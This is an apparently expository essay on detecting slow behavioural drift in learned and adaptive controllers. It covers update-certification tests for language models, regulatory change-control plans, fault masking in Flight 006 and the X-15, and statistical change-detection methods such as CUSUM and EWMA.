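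An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the operator looks. One version works with a running score that starts at 1. Let ε now stand for the tolerated leakage and choose a smaller number q. After each input outside the declared region, the operator multiplies the score by

(1 − q)/(1 − ε) if the two models agree, or q/ε if they disagree

Agreement raises the score slightly and disagreement lowers it. If the true leakage is ε or more, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an error rate α of 5%, the operator can certify the update as soon as the score reaches 20, whether on the first day or in the third month.

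With q = 0 and a tolerance of 2%, 149 agreements in a row are enough to certify an update, but a single disagreement sets the score to zero permanently. Usama and Qadir therefore average the scores for several values of q. An update with no leakage then needs 172 inputs, and one with a true leakage of 1% needs a median of 1,070. The test can only certify that leakage is below the tolerance, so a score that stays low may mean that the leakage is too high or that the operator hasn't collected enough data yet.

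The theory assumes that the inputs are independent draws from normal traffic and that nobody has used them to train or select the update. An operator who keeps choosing new versions by their results on the same test set loses the guarantee, unless the test corrects for every version that could have been chosen. The hotel valve controller's nightly evaluation on reserved Sundays would have this problem if the operator used the same Sundays to choose which version to run each time.

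### Adding up the leakage over a model's lifetime

Certified updates can still accumulate. Let ℓ(t) be the share of all inputs on which update t changes a decision outside its own declared region. After T updates,

P(the first and last versions disagree, outside every declared region) ≤ ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(T)

If the first and last versions make different decisions on an input, at least one update must have changed the decision. If the input lies outside every declared region, that change was leakage.

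At 5% leakage per update, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates, which is less than three weeks for a controller that updates every night. The bound then gives no information about the model, since no probability can exceed 100%. At 1% per update, the bound would last for 100 updates, but a stricter tolerance helps only up to a point because numerical noise alone changed 0.4 to 1.2% of decisions in the models tested. The bound also covers fewer inputs over time, because each update may declare a new region and the bound excludes all of them.

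The bound assumes the worst case, in which each update changes different decisions and no later update reverses them, so the actual change can be much smaller. Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates to each of their two main models. Without anchoring, 19.0% of decisions outside the declared regions had changed on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. With anchoring, 4.3% and 5.8% had changed, while the limits certified for each update added up to 12.0% and 17.6%. By comparing the last version directly with the original, they could certify limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. Operators who still have the original model can therefore get a much tighter limit this way than by adding up the certificates for each update.

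A low average can also hide a severe local change. One anchored update that taught Qwen false facts had a leakage of only 5.3%, but it changed about 90% of its answers to one group of related questions about other subjects. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each group of inputs that matters. In a cooling plant, one such group might be the hottest days of the year.

### What a continuous controller would need

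Feng and colleagues studied simulated classifiers, and Usama and Qadir studied language models making decisions that are easy to compare. But in open-ended chat, running the same model with different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21% of responses, and the method could not certify any update.

A pump controller chooses from a continuous range of speeds, so two versions will almost never issue exactly the same command, and nearly every input would count as changed. The operator would need to set a tolerance, for example by counting a change only when two commands differ by more than 2 percentage points.

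Such a tolerance allows bio-creep again. In the chilled-water example, the weekly rise of 0.2 points would never count as a change from one version to the next, although it adds up to 10.4 points in a year. The proof of the lifetime bound also fails, because it relies on the first and last decisions being the same when no update changes a decision. With a tolerance of δ, T acceptable updates can move the command by up to T × δ. To keep the total within 2 points over 52 weekly updates, δ would have to be about 0.04 points, which may well be less than the random variation between two training runs. Comparing each version directly with the first approved one avoids this problem, but Feng and colleagues' periodic simulation suggests that operators should compare with later versions too.

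Operators would also have to spread the test inputs over different days, loads and seasons, or use a statistical test designed for dependent data. Readings taken a minute apart in the same plant are nearly identical, so a thousand readings from one afternoon are not a thousand independent draws.

While the old controller runs the plant, comparing commands tests the new one only on states that the old one produces. Once installed, the new controller can take the plant into states that the comparison didn't cover. Engineers would therefore also need to test the new controller in closed loop, first on a simulator and then on the plant under tight limits, with tolerances on temperatures and control effort as well as on individual commands.

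### Rules for changes declared in advance

Regulators of medical devices already let manufacturers declare changes in advance. In the United States, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and include an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. Some modifications still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

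The legal basis is a 2022 law. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined Change Control Plans For Devices* waives the supplemental application for a change to an approved device if the change is consistent with its approved plan. Another clause addresses a form of bio-creep between products. Many new devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, known as the predicate. Only the version cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate, so a manufacturer can't use an updated version as the standard for its next device. The clause does not specify how to validate successive updates of the same device. A plan that required testing each version only against its predecessor could still allow the losses that Feng and colleagues found under Reset.

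In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices based on generative AI. The paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, and comments are due by 19 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. As Usama and Qadir summarise it, a change that results from learning does not need a new assessment if the initial conformity assessment covered it. They argue that the American and European rules both assume there is evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer had declared it would. They know of no earlier method that provides such evidence for language models.

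*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a different test, used by China's medical device regulator. The regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use. An update that retrains the model on new data counts as major, and needs a new submission, if the change in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. Minor updates do not create a new registration, so each one in a series is compared with the same registered version. But a modest loss will seldom be statistically significant on a small test set, so whether the rule catches it depends heavily on how much test data the manufacturer uses.

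All these approaches depend on distinct versions that someone can test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers language models that might one day learn continuously from their users. It suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it beyond that limit, but describes the idea as not yet fully developed. For a learned controller, the drift distance D from the approved policy could serve as the measure if the approval also specified the reference states and the largest acceptable change in each.

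## How do conventional controllers fail differently?

A controller with fixed gains does not drift, but its feedback can hide a fault in the plant. An adaptive controller, which adjusts its own gains while it runs, can drift, and researchers had described how by the mid-1980s. Comparing learned controllers with these two conventional types helps show what is new about their drift.

### Faults around a fixed controller

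A PID controller computes its command as

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where e is the present error. Engineers choose the three gains when they install the system, and the gains stay the same until someone retunes it. The command can still differ between two moments with the same present error, because the integral term carries a memory of past errors. But if the reference states include that memory, the drift distance D is exactly zero.

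Conventional controllers usually fail because of faulty sensors, faulty actuators or poorly chosen gains. If a sensor reads half a degree high, the controller holds the air half a degree below its target, and the log shows no error. A sticking valve causes a slow oscillation, because friction holds the stem still while the integral term grows, then the stem jumps too far and the cycle repeats.

A valve that has reached the end of its travel is saturated, and saturation can lead to integral windup. Suppose Ki is 1 percentage point of valve opening per degree per minute, and the air stays 2 degrees too warm for half an hour with the valve fully open. The integral term grows by 60 points that the valve cannot deliver. If the air then becomes 1 degree too cold, the term takes an hour to fall by the same amount, ignoring the other two terms. Many controllers avoid windup by halting the integral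 when the valve reaches its limit.

A poorly tuned PID loop responds slowly or oscillates, but an engineer can read its three gains and compare them with the values chosen at installation.

El-Kebir, Berlin and colleagues (2023), in *Viability under Degraded Control Authority*, distinguish two ways in which an actuator can degrade. They write the degraded plant as

dx/dt = f(x) + R·g(x)·P·u

where P alters the command itself and R alters what the resulting action achieves. Friction, saturation and a dead band, in which small commands have no effect, all belong in P. So does crossed wiring that sends a command to the wrong actuator. A misaligned actuator belongs in R.

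### How feedback hides a failing valve

Take a cooling valve that normally stands 50% open, and suppose that deposits gradually reduce its effect to a fraction g of what it was. To deliver the same cooling, the controller has to open it to

v = 50% / g

| Remaining effect | Valve opening | Share of the required cooling delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 83.3% | 100% |
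| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 80% |

The room temperature looks normal until the valve has lost half its effect. After that the valve is fully open and the room warms up. On a hot day, when a healthy valve would need to be 70% open, this happens once the valve has lost 30% of its effect.

Even the gradual decline barely affects the temperature. If the valve loses a fifth of its effect over a year, its opening has to rise by 12.5 points. With the Ki from the windup example, the integral term can produce that rise from an average error of about 0.00002 degrees, which is far too small for a building's thermometer to register.

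The fault now shows in the valve opening, which is part of the control effort, rather than in the temperature. Feedback hides the fault from anyone who watches only the temperature but leaves a record of it in the command log, whereas an update can remove that record too.

Esna Ashari and Feron (2018) note in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault, making it harder to detect. They tested detectors based on an observer, a model of the plant that receives the same commands and predicts the measurements. The difference between measurement and prediction, called the residual, should stay near zero in a healthy plant. For the failing valve, the model would predict more cooling from a 62.5% opening than the plant delivers.

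The tests used a laboratory helicopter with an ordinary feedback controller. The detectors responded to a sideways force, a small weight on one propeller and a heavy weight on the main arm. These faults began abruptly, so the tests do not show how well the detectors would find a loss spread over months. The method also needs a fixed model. If staff refitted the model to recent data from the worn valve, the residual could return to zero.

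Engineers sometimes deliberately hide a fault so that an existing controller can keep working, a technique called fault hiding. El-Kebir and colleagues propose estimating P from operating data, then sending the actuator whatever command will produce the intended effect. With the failing valve, such software would turn a command of 50% into 62.5%. The controller's own command would then look normal too, and the estimate of P would become an important record of the wear. El-Kebir and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated heating problem, assuming that the software knew the full state without error and that there were no outside disturbances.

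### Flight 006

In February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its right outer engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the flight recorder's readings for the minutes that followed.

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could steer only with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It therefore turned the control wheel further and further to the left.

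| Time | Control wheel | Roll of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the roll hardly changed while the autopilot used up its remaining control authority. The heading moved by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50, and the aircraft rolled over and dived. He regained stable flight at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard suffered serious injuries.

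The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", but it did not attribute the accident to an autopilot fault. It gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments properly, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The masking also ended before the upset. For nearly a minute before the captain disconnected the autopilot, his attitude indicator showed a growing roll to the right, but he was concentrating on the falling airspeed.

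The wheel's position was an earlier warning. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure until the wheel was roughly centred, so a large deflection meant the aircraft needed rudder. The captain did not normally include the wheel in his scan of the instruments, and his hands were not on it.

### When a controller adjusts its own gains

An adaptive controller contains a rule for changing its own parameters. Take a tank whose level should stay constant, and let x be the level error in centimetres. The controller pumps water in or out at a rate proportional to the error, while an unmeasured inflow raises the level by d centimetres a minute:

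dx/dt = −k·x + d

A simple adaptation law raises the gain k for as long as there is an error:

dk/dt = γ·x²

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Without the inflow, the error dies away and the gain settles. With a constant inflow, the error settles near d/k and never quite reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising. Substituting d/k for x gives

k³ ≈ k₀³ + 3γd²·t

If the gain starts at 2 per minute, with γ equal to 1 and an inflow of 0.5 centimetres a minute, the level error is initially about 0.25 centimetres. After three and a half days, the gain has reached 15.7 per minute and the error has fallen to 0.03 centimetres, so someone monitoring the level would see only an improvement.

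Suppose the pump responds with a delay of six seconds (0.1 minutes), which the designers left out of their model. A loop of this kind is stable only while the gain multiplied by the delay is below π/2, so the gain must stay below 15.7. Above that limit, the level starts to oscillate, which increases x² and makes the gain rise faster. Sensor noise alone can also raise the gain, because x² is never negative.

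Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1985 that standard adaptive controllers of the time had this weakness. Their simulated plant had fast dynamics that the controller's model omitted, like the delay in the tank. With a constant target and a small oscillating disturbance, the controller's parameters drifted until the loop became unstable.

A controller with several parameters can also drift because routine operation gives it too little information. Suppose its command is

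u = θ₁·r + θ₂·y

where r is the target and y the measurement. While the plant holds both at 1, only the sum of the two parameters affects the command. The pairs (3, −2), (1, 0) and (−1, 2) all give a command of 1, so noise can move the parameters from one pair to another without any visible effect. But they respond very differently to a deviation in y. With θ₂ at −2 the controller opposes it, at 0 it does nothing, and at 2 it makes the deviation worse.

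Brian Anderson explained in 1985 how slow parameter drift in an adaptive controller can cause bursts of oscillation. Once the feedback no longer stabilises the plant, the output begins to oscillate. The resulting difference between the target and the measurement gives the adaptation law the information it lacked, so the parameters return to values that work. The oscillation then stops and the slow drift begins again. A recording made between bursts would show the plant behaving normally.

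Control engineers developed several remedies. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be the work of noise or an ordinary disturbance. If adaptation in the tank stops below an error of 0.1 centimetres, the gain stops at 5. A leakage term pulls the gain back continuously:

dk/dt = γ·x² − σ·k

With σ at 0.002 per minute, the gain again settles at 5. Leakage works much like mixing trusted examples into a learned controller's training data, since both pull the parameters or commands back towards a fixed reference. But leakage also lowers a gain that needs to be high.

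Both remedies depend on a reasonable estimate of the disturbance. If the inflow rose to 2 centimetres a minute, the gain could reach 20 before the error entered the dead zone, but the loop would become unstable before the gain got that high. With leakage, the gain would settle at about 12.6, still below the limit but with much less margin.

Persistent excitation means the signals keep varying enough to determine every parameter. In the two-parameter example, r and y have to vary in different ways, not just rise and fall together. Operators can add small test signals to achieve this, though these disturb the process. Persistent excitation would not help the tank, because that adaptation law can only raise the gain.

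### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew so high that its control surfaces had almost no air to act on. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes it, the system raised its gain until the aircraft's controls were on the verge of oscillating, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove these adjustments as

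y = |filtered controller output| − threshold

The filter passed the frequencies at which instability was likely. The gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive. At high altitude, where the control surfaces had little effect, the gain went to its maximum.

The system flew 65 times and gave the pilot a nearly constant response across very different flight conditions. It could also hide faults. NASA reported that pilots generally did not notice failures of electronic components, and attributed this to the adaptive gain, duplicate components and automatic monitors. In the same report, NASA noted that pilot commands could reduce the gain at the wrong moment, and that in some conditions the gain rose above its critical value and the aircraft's motions grew.

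On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the trouble to electrical arcing in an experiment, which began one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

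According to Barshi and colleagues, the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and they think the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged it when he switched to manual control. But they trace the start of the accident to the experiment, which had not undergone environmental testing, and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert him. They conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission.

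Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger part in the accident. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and found that the adaptive gains could not compensate. This is weaker evidence about how the accident began, since they had no flight recordings of the crash and had to assume the size of the loss. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. They claim that a modern adaptive controller would have completed all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely, which goes well beyond what a simulation of one failure can show.

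The accident differs from the drift in the tank because the MH-96 was designed to change its gain quickly, but it shows the danger of an adaptation rule that keeps a controller close to instability. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes it as the only fatal aerospace flight accident on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller up to that time.

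NASA later returned to adaptive control in a more limited role. VanZwieten (2017) describes the flight controller of the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket. The controller combines a PID controller, whose gains follow a schedule set in advance, with an adaptive component that modifies the PID controller's response. In test cases, the adaptive component made the system more robust without reducing its performance under the conditions it was designed for.

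### A fixed loop around a learned signal

When engineers combine a learned component with a PID loop, the loop can hide the learned component's faults. In a hypothetical example, a learned model estimates how far a cooling valve should open, and a feedback loop can correct the estimate by up to 20 points in either direction.

If the model's signal disappears, the software can detect the gap and give the feedback loop the full range of the valve. If the signal freezes at 60%, it still looks valid, and the loop can only adjust the valve between 40 and 80%. The temperature stays normal as long as the plant needs an opening in that range. When the required opening falls to 30%, the valve stays at 40% and the room becomes too cold. A frozen signal can therefore do more harm than a missing one if the software checks for missing signals.

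A slow drift in the estimate would stay hidden in the same way until it used up the 20 points. The size of the loop's correction would reveal the drift earlier, much as the captain of Flight 006 could have noticed the problem from the wheel.

### How much of learned drift is new?

The table compares a fixed PID controller, an adaptive controller with a few gains and a neural-network controller that operators update by training.

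| | Fixed | Adaptive | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | only the stored error, until someone retunes the gains | a few gains, while the plant runs | any of the weights, at each training run |
| Written specification | the control law and its settings | the control law and the adaptation law | the training goal and data, but seldom the right action for each state |
| Can engineers read the parameters? | yes | yes, if the software logs them | they can read the numbers but seldom interpret them |
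| Does a change stay local? | no, a gain affects every state in which its term is active | no, for the same reason | it can |
| What an update resets | the gains, and often the stored error | the gains, if a restart returns them to their initial values | the weights, and often the monitor's baseline |
| Signal that shows the fault | the command, such as the valve opening | the logged gains, and later an oscillation | the commands in fixed reference states |

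Conventional adaptive controllers can also drift slowly without visible signs. In the tank, the controller moved towards instability while its results improved, and in the two-parameter example, steady operation did not stop the parameters from drifting. A network that trains every night on logs from mild weather has a similar problem, because those logs contain little data about peak load. Training can therefore change the network's commands at peak load as a side effect of fitting other data.

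Some remedies also have close counterparts in adaptive control. Anchoring, which Usama and Qadir used to keep an updated language model close to its predecessor, works much like leakage. Adding data from rare conditions serves the same purpose as persistent excitation. But stability proofs for adaptive controllers usually assume that a few parameters enter the command in a known way, so they do not automatically apply to a large network.

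Learned controllers are harder to check because their parameters can't be interpreted individually. An engineer who sees a gain of 14 in the tank's log can compare it with the limit of 15.7 and intervene. A single network weight has no comparable limit, because its effect depends on all the other weights.

Local changes make testing harder too. A PID controller has three gains, so three well-chosen reference states are enough to determine them. If the commands in those states have not changed, neither have the gains, and D is zero everywhere. A network can pass the same test and still have changed in a state that nobody tested. Some conventional controllers use different gains in different operating ranges, so a mistake in one range would also be local, but an engineer could find it by reading the table of gains.

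Most of the evidence that large networks change in this way comes from other kinds of system. In Usama and Qadir's tests, for example, a language model's low average leakage hid a large change in one group of answers. A pump controller might be less prone to such changes because it has far fewer inputs and its correct commands usually vary smoothly with temperature and load.

Drift in a learned controller can also continue longer without causing an obvious failure. In an adaptive controller, a drifting gain often ends in an oscillation that operators can see. A learned controller that runs its pumps slightly too fast may never become unstable, and may just waste more electricity each month.

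## Which statistical tests detect a slow change?

A drift test has to distinguish a small, lasting change from noise. Feedback holds a plant's output near its target, which can hide drift, so the choice of readings matters as much as the choice of test.

### What to measure when the output stays on target

The most direct signal is control effort. In *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) studied how sudden and ramp-shaped disturbances affect the measurement and the command in a PID-controlled process. They suggest that charting the two separately may make it easier to see what the disturbance did and how the controller responded. Control effort also varies with the weather and the load, so staff have to compare readings taken under similar conditions.

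Time at actuator limits is the share of operating hours that an actuator spends at the end of its range, such as when a valve is fully open. It is easy to log but shows drift late. On an ordinary day, the failing cooling valve described earlier would not reach its limit until it had lost half its effect.

Prediction residuals, such as those of the observer described earlier, depend on a model of the plant. The simplest model is a mass or energy balance, which retraining cannot alter. The textbook chapter *Process Monitoring* describes two connected process units. The measured flows in and out differ by 25% in one unit and by −34% in the other, but by only 4% across the pair, which suggests a faulty meter on a stream between them.

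Operator interventions can reveal problems that no sensor measures, but the counts are usually small and depend on who is on shift. If operators override a controller independently at an average rate of twice a month, a month with five or more overrides will occur by chance about once in 19 months.

Changes in the plant can move all of these signals too, so the worked example below uses the command in a fixed reference state.

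### Three ways to use the readings

Let x(t) be the deviation of reading t from the baseline, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A threshold chart, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s, raises an alarm when

|x(t)| > 3σ

If the noise is normally distributed, 99.73% of readings stay within the chart's three-standard-deviation limits when nothing has changed, so a false alarm occurs about once in 370 readings. Because the chart tests each reading separately, ten readings in a row could each be one standard deviation too high without triggering an alarm.

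An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent readings more weight but never entirely forgets the old ones:

Z(t) = w·x(t) + (1 − w)·Z(t−1)

Averaging reduces the noise. For independent readings, the standard deviation of Z settles at σ·√(w/(2 − w)) (*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream*, 2022). When w is 0.2, this equals σ/3, so a limit set at three standard deviations of Z is only 1σ from the baseline.

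The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the rule as a pair of sums, one for each direction. The upward one is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often half of σ, is subtracted from every reading so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The floor at zero also matters. Without it, a long normal period would leave a large negative sum, and a later drift would have to cancel that before it could trigger an alarm.

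### The chilled-water plant, week by week

Suppose staff in the chilled-water example take the weekly reading from the running plant when conditions are close to the reference state, instead of from a copy of the controller. The readings then scatter around the true command with a standard deviation of 1 point. The drift is still 0.2 points a week. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, and the EWMA has a weight of 0.2 and a limit of 1. The table leaves out the noise.

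| Week | Deviation from original baseline | EWMA | CUSUM | CUSUM, with baseline and sum reset every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.11 | 4.9 | 0 |
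| 10 | 2.0 | 1.29 | 6.4 | 0 |

The EWMA passes its limit in week 9 and the CUSUM in week 10, but the deviation does not reach the threshold chart's 3-point limit until week 15. With the resets, the CUSUM never exceeds 0.4.

Noise triggers some alarms earlier, so the CUSUM takes about nine weeks on average to raise an alarm, usually between weeks 6 and 12, compared with an average of about 11 weeks for the threshold chart. Resetting both the baseline and the sum every four weeks leaves the CUSUM with only about a 1% chance of raising an alarm in each interval.

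Resetting the baseline does more harm than clearing the sum. If staff clear the sum every four weeks but keep the original baseline, then without noise, the alarm still comes in week 12. If they keep the sum but reset the baseline every four weeks, the noise-free sum never exceeds 0.4, because the average deviation in each interval equals the allowance. Noise would carry that sum over the limit after about nine months on average.

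### False alarms and detection delay

The in-control run length is the average number of readings before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a two-sided CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5σ and a limit of 5σ, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 465 readings. With σ at 1 point and one reading a week, that is 465 weeks, or about nine years. The upward sum alone would average about 930 weeks. The two-sided chart still has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one false alarm in any given year.

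The run length is measured in readings, so the time between false alarms depends on how often readings are taken. With daily readings, the same settings would give a false alarm about every 15 months. An operator taking weekly readings from each of a hundred plants could expect a false alarm about every five weeks across all of them.

JMP, a maker of statistical software, compares how many readings each chart needs on average to detect a change that arrives all at once and stays:

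| Size of the change, in σ | Threshold chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small changes much sooner than the threshold chart but has no advantage for large ones. In the chilled-water plant, the deviation soon grows to 2σ, so the CUSUM leads by only about two weeks. Its lead would be larger for a slower drift, because the deviation would stay small for longer.

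Lowering the CUSUM limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. A limit of 4 would move the noise-free alarm from week 10 to week 9 but reduce the in-control run length from 465 weeks to 168. The allowance should be half the size of the change that staff want to detect, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. That rule is for sudden changes and matters less for a ramp. An allowance of 0.25 needs a limit of about 8 to keep the in-control run length near 370 weeks, and the noise-free alarm again comes in week 10.

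A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, whereas the anytime-valid test for updates can run forever with a bounded chance of ever giving one. Staff therefore need a plan for investigating alarms before raising the limit.

### Tests that choose their own baseline

CUSUM needs a known baseline. The Page-Hinkley test, a variant common in software that monitors data streams, uses the average of all readings so far, x̄(t). For an upward change it computes

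m(t) = m(t−1) + x(t) − x̄(t) − k

and raises an alarm when m(t) rises more than h above its lowest value so far. This is convenient when nobody has recorded the normal level, but the average follows the drift. If monitoring and drift begin together, a steady ramp pulls the average up half as fast as the readings. With the same allowance and limit as before, the noise-free alarm in the chilled-water plant comes in week 16. A long record of normal readings before the drift would hold the average down and shorten the delay.

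Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent readings and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. Let the parts have n₀ and n₁ readings, out of n in total, and scale the readings to lie between 0 and 1. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

the method reports a change and discards the oldest readings. The number δ sets the tolerated rate of false alarms.

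This test suits streams with thousands of readings. If the pump command can vary over 20 points and δ is 5%, the test would need a difference of about 11 points between the averages of the two halves of a year of weekly readings. The drift produces a difference of only 5.2 points, and no other split does better. Versions that use the measured variance need a smaller difference.

Each time the method finds a change, it discards the old average and treats the recent readings as normal, as staff do when they reset a baseline. Monitoring software that has to track slow drift over years should save the discarded averages.

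### Tests built for a ramp

The standard tests look for a level that jumps and then stays put. If the size and date of the jump are unknown, a generalized likelihood ratio test tries every possible date. For a jump w readings ago it computes

√w · (average of the last w readings) / σ

and raises an alarm when the largest result exceeds a limit. The matching test for a ramp gives later readings more weight, because the drift has had longer to grow. If i counts the weeks since a possible starting date, the score is

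Σ i·x(i) / (σ·√(Σ i²))

After ten weeks of drift in the chilled-water plant, the noise-free score is 3.9 for the ramp test and 3.7 for the jump test. The ramp test's advantage stays near 6% regardless of how long the drift lasts, because a jump in the right place fits a ramp quite well. A dedicated ramp test therefore adds little unless the monitor must also estimate the rate of drift.

Both tests have to search the past readings again each time a new one arrives. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, calls this a major drawback because the score has no simple update rule. For one reading a week, the extra computation is negligible.

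Calculating how long a test takes to detect a steady drift is more useful than changing the test, because published tables of detection delay usually assume a sudden jump. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) documents free software that computes run lengths (the number of samples before an alarm) for EWMA and CUSUM charts when the mean drifts steadily.

### Readings that depend on one another

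The run lengths above assume that the noise is independent from one reading to the next. This is seldom true in a feedback loop, because each command affects the next measurement. Heat stored in the building also links successive readings.

A simple model of such noise is

x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is fresh, independent noise and φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. When φ is positive, deviations come in runs, and a CUSUM adds up each run as if it were drift. Over many readings, the variance of their sum is larger by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3 when φ is 0.5. By a standard approximation, the false alarms in the worked example would then come less than a year apart instead of nine.

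One remedy is to recalculate the allowance and the limit. Multiplying both by √3 roughly restores the original false-alarm rate but delays the noise-free alarm from week 10 to week 14.

Another option is to fit the model and run the CUSUM on its residuals, x(t) − φ·x(t−1), which are independent if the model is right. But the residuals contain only about half of the drift. With the settings scaled to the residuals' smaller noise, the alarm comes in week 13. The extra delay is hard to avoid because correlated readings carry less information than independent ones.

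Modelling the residuals can also mask the drift. If staff refit the model to data that already contain the ramp, the estimate of φ moves towards 1. With φ at 1, each residual is the change since the previous reading, which is always 0.2 points a week apart from noise. That is below the allowance, so only noise can trigger the alarm. Staff should fit the model on an early period and keep it fixed.

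When readings are plentiful, taking fewer of them, spaced further apart, is often sufficient to make the correlation between them negligible. If the correlation between readings a minute apart is 0.9 and declines as in the model, it is only about 0.002 between readings an hour apart.

### Critical slowing down

A rise in the correlation can itself be a warning sign. As a loop approaches instability, it usually takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. In the model above, φ is also the share of a disturbance that remains one reading later. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the time for half the disturbance to disappear grows from one reading to nearly seven. The variance of the readings equals the variance of e divided by (1 − φ²), so it becomes almost four times as large.

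van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, tested this idea on small four-rotor drones with damaged propellers. They flew an autonomous drone 247 times, for about a minute each, with no damage or with 10% or 15% of one propeller blade missing. At 30% damage the drone could not fly stably, and at 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions. Neither this drone nor a second, piloted one used a learned controller.

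The researchers measured rotor speed, which reflects the controller's commands and drives the aircraft. They removed slow trends and computed the correlation between successive readings, 0.002 seconds apart, over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. They compared the median correlation for each rotor and flight. A randomly chosen median from the flights with 10% damage was higher than one from the undamaged flights 59% of the time, and at 15% damage it was higher 76% of the time. In another 120 flights, the piloted drone could still hover with 55% damage, and its correlations also rose as the damage increased.

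These results show a real shift across many flights, but a 59% chance is little better than guessing when judging a single flight. The statistical tests treated the four rotors of one flight as independent, although they shared wind and battery, so the reported significance is probably overstated. The damage came in fixed steps between flights, and the team computed the correlations afterwards. They did not test variance as a warning sign in the flights.

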